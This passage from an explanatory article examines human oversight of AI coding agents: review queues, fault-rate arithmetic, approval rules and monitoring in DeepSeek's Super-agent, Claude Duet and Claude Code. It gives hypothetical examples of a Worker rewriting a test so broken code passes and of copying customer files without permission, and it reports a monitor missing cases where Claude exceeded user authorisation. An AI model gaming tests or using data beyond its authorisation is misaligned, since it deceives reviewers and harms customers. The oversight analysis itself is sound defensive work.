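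Super-agent lets users step in at any time, but its default view does not show a Worker's steps, so developers are less likely to notice a reason to redirect it. According to Anthropic, the most common reason people interrupted Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at about a third of interruptions. A developer who sees only the finished pull request could make that correction only after the Worker had finished building on the wrong assumption.

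Correcting a Worker's mistakes only after it finishes may be acceptable when agents are cheap and fast. If a task takes 12 minutes, throwing away a bad result wastes 12 minutes of machine time, while watching the Worker could take 12 minutes of a developer's day. After a six-hour rewrite, however, a reviewer may accept a poor structure because replacing it would delay the team by another day. For tasks that long, a team could have the Worker post a short plan first, and perhaps a working version halfway through.

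Developers may also lose some of the knowledge they need to judge code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. The participants were learning something new and used a chat assistant, so the result is weak evidence about experts reviewing familiar code. It is more relevant to a team that expects its junior developers to become its next reviewers.

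Many developers sometimes use AI-written code without checking it, even though they do not fully trust it. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers that Sonar published in January 2026, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from such findings. The gap is still plausible, because checking takes time and most of the code probably works.

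Code written by agents still changes in review. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Miku Watanabe and colleagues examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. The projects merged 84% of them, but about 45% of the merged ones needed changes first. Agents have become much better since, so these percentages are probably out of date. They still suggest that a team that almost never revises its agent's code should check whether the agent has become that good or the reviewers have stopped reading the code.

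### How three times the changes can mean six times the faults

An invented team shows how these effects combine. The team gets 20 changes a day from its agents, 10% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones. The number of faulty changes it merges each day is:

faulty changes merged = changes × share faulty × share missed

Suppose a team makes 20 code changes a day, 10% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones. The team then merges 20 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.4 faulty changes a day, or two in a five-day week. Software then takes over coordination, and the number of changes rises to 60 a day, with the same share faulty. The reviewers still have only two hours a day, so each change gets 2 minutes instead of 6. If they now catch 60% of the faulty changes, the team merges 60 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2.4 faulty changes a day, or 12 a week.

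The number of changes has tripled and the share of faulty changes that reviewers miss has doubled, so six times as many faults are merged. To return to 0.4 merged faults a day by review alone, reviewers would have to catch 93% of faulty changes, more than they caught when they had three times as long to check each change. Alternatively, the agents would have to reduce the share of changes that are faulty from 10% to below 2%.

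The extra faults may still be worth accepting. If reviewers never reject good code, the team merges 54 good changes a day instead of 18. If each merged fault creates eight hours of work, the two extra faults add 16 hours a day, and the 36 extra good changes make up for that if each saves at least 27 minutes. That seems realistic for an internal tool. For software that handles payments, one fault could create far more than eight hours of work, and the team might do better to limit the agent to 20 changes.

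A real team does not know what share of faults its reviewers catch, but it can estimate this by having two people review the same changes separately. If one finds eight faults, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists, then the first reviewer caught four of the second's six, which gives an estimated catch rate of about 67%. This is probably too high, because both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult faults, but it is still more informative than asking reviewers how careful they are.

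### What the Watchdog can replace

Some checking needs no human judgment, such as when a developer opens a session every ten minutes to see whether the agent has stalled. The Watchdog in DeepSeek's full design could do this, but teams that use the prototype will still have to check for stalls themselves.

A Worker can make steady progress towards a bad result. Suppose it cannot get the export button to pass a test, so it changes the test to expect an empty page. The number of failing tests drops to zero, and the Worker finishes on time. A Watchdog that looks for repeated commands would find nothing wrong. One that uses a model might notice the changed test, but it would have to work out whether the mistake was in the old test or the new code.

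Even when code passes its tests legitimately, reviewers still have a lot to judge. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research group METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review pull requests by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests. Unlike a Super-agent Worker, these agents could not respond to comments and try again, and current agents are better. But passing the tests did not show whether a change fitted the rest of the project or whether the maintainers wanted it in that form.

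A Worker might be on schedule and eventually produce a correct fix, but use data without permission along the way. For example, it might reproduce a crash quickly by copying real customers' files into its test environment, though nobody had allowed it to use them. To detect this, a monitor would need to know what the team permits as well as what the Worker is trying to achieve.

Claude Code's auto mode includes such a monitor. In Anthropic's tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user had authorised. That is still useful, particularly if the alternative is a person who approves everything, but a team would not want to rely on the monitor alone for an action that could delete its customers' data.

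The Watchdog's repairs also belong in the log. If it restarts a Worker four times on the same bug and the fifth attempt succeeds, the reviewer sees an ordinary pull request. The four failures could mean the bug is difficult, the instructions are unclear, or the last attempt avoided the problem instead of solving it. If the pull request mentioned the failures, the reviewer would know to look more closely.

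### Claude Duet and approval by type of action

Claude Duet handles some of this checking by requiring approval for sending, paying, signing and deleting, according to 字母榜. A payment, for example, needs approval even if every earlier step was correct.

The prototype's default rule on merging is similar. The agent can investigate, write code and open a pull request on its own, but a person decides whether the code enters the main version. Duet also needs approval to send a message, while Super-agent's Router replies to colleagues by itself. Replying without approval is reasonable if the Router posts under the agent's own name in the team's chat, where colleagues can correct it. A mistake is harder to fix in an email that a customer believes came from the user.

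A merge is also easier to undo than a payment, at least in principle, because a developer can revert the change and restore the earlier code. But many teams release their software automatically after every merge, so approving a merge effectively approves a release. A faulty change may then reach customers within minutes, and reverting it will not restore data it has already deleted.

Duet's approach can require many approvals, a burden DeepSeek wants to avoid. Someone who sends 40 emails a day through Duet would have to approve all 40, and might soon do so as automatically as Claude Code users approve commands. Grouping the drafts would reduce interruptions but could encourage the user to approve a whole page at once. Requiring approval works best when the listed actions are rare or a mistake would be serious. For a coding agent, deleting a customer database fits that description much better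 than opening a pull request.

### Signs that oversight is failing

A growing review queue is usually the earliest sign that agents are producing work faster than the team can check it, and the easiest to measure. If agents open 25 pull requests a day and the team reviews 20, the queue grows by 25 in a working week. Once it reaches 60, a new pull request waits about three days, and other merges may make it out of date in that time. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found in 2025 that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time rose by 91%.

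Reviewing faster raises the share of faults that reviewers miss, so it is safer to reduce the amount of new work that needs review. The team can switch the prototype out of automatic mode, so that it records unrequested work instead of doing it, and clear the queue before switching back. If the queue keeps growing from requested work alone, the team has to limit requests or give more people time to review.

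Approvals without comments are harder to interpret, because a good two-line fix needs no comment. Review time is more revealing, since someone who approves a 400-line change 40 seconds after opening it has not read it. A team that often sees such quick approvals could ask for smaller pull requests and have reviewers write one sentence on what they checked. If those sentences soon become identical, the team can put a known fault in a test pull request and see who finds it.

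Reverted changes show which faults got past review, though often weeks later. If a team normally reverts one change in 50, it will revert three or more in a batch of 50 about 8% of the time by chance alone, but four or more only about 2% of the time, so four reverts are a good reason to investigate. The team should find out where each mistake began. It can prevent misunderstood requests with a clearer rule or an earlier question, and add a new test when a coding error has passed all the existing ones. A low count is reassuring only if people use the changed features, because otherwise faults may go unnoticed.

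The most serious warning sign is a merged change that nobody can explain. A team can check for this by picking one merged change at random each week and asking the person who merged it what it does, why the program needed it and what removing it might break. The person may look at the code but not ask the agent, whose explanation could be just as wrong as the code. If nobody can answer, the team should stop the agent's work on that part of the program until a developer has studied it. If that would take longer than rewriting the change, reverting it is less work.
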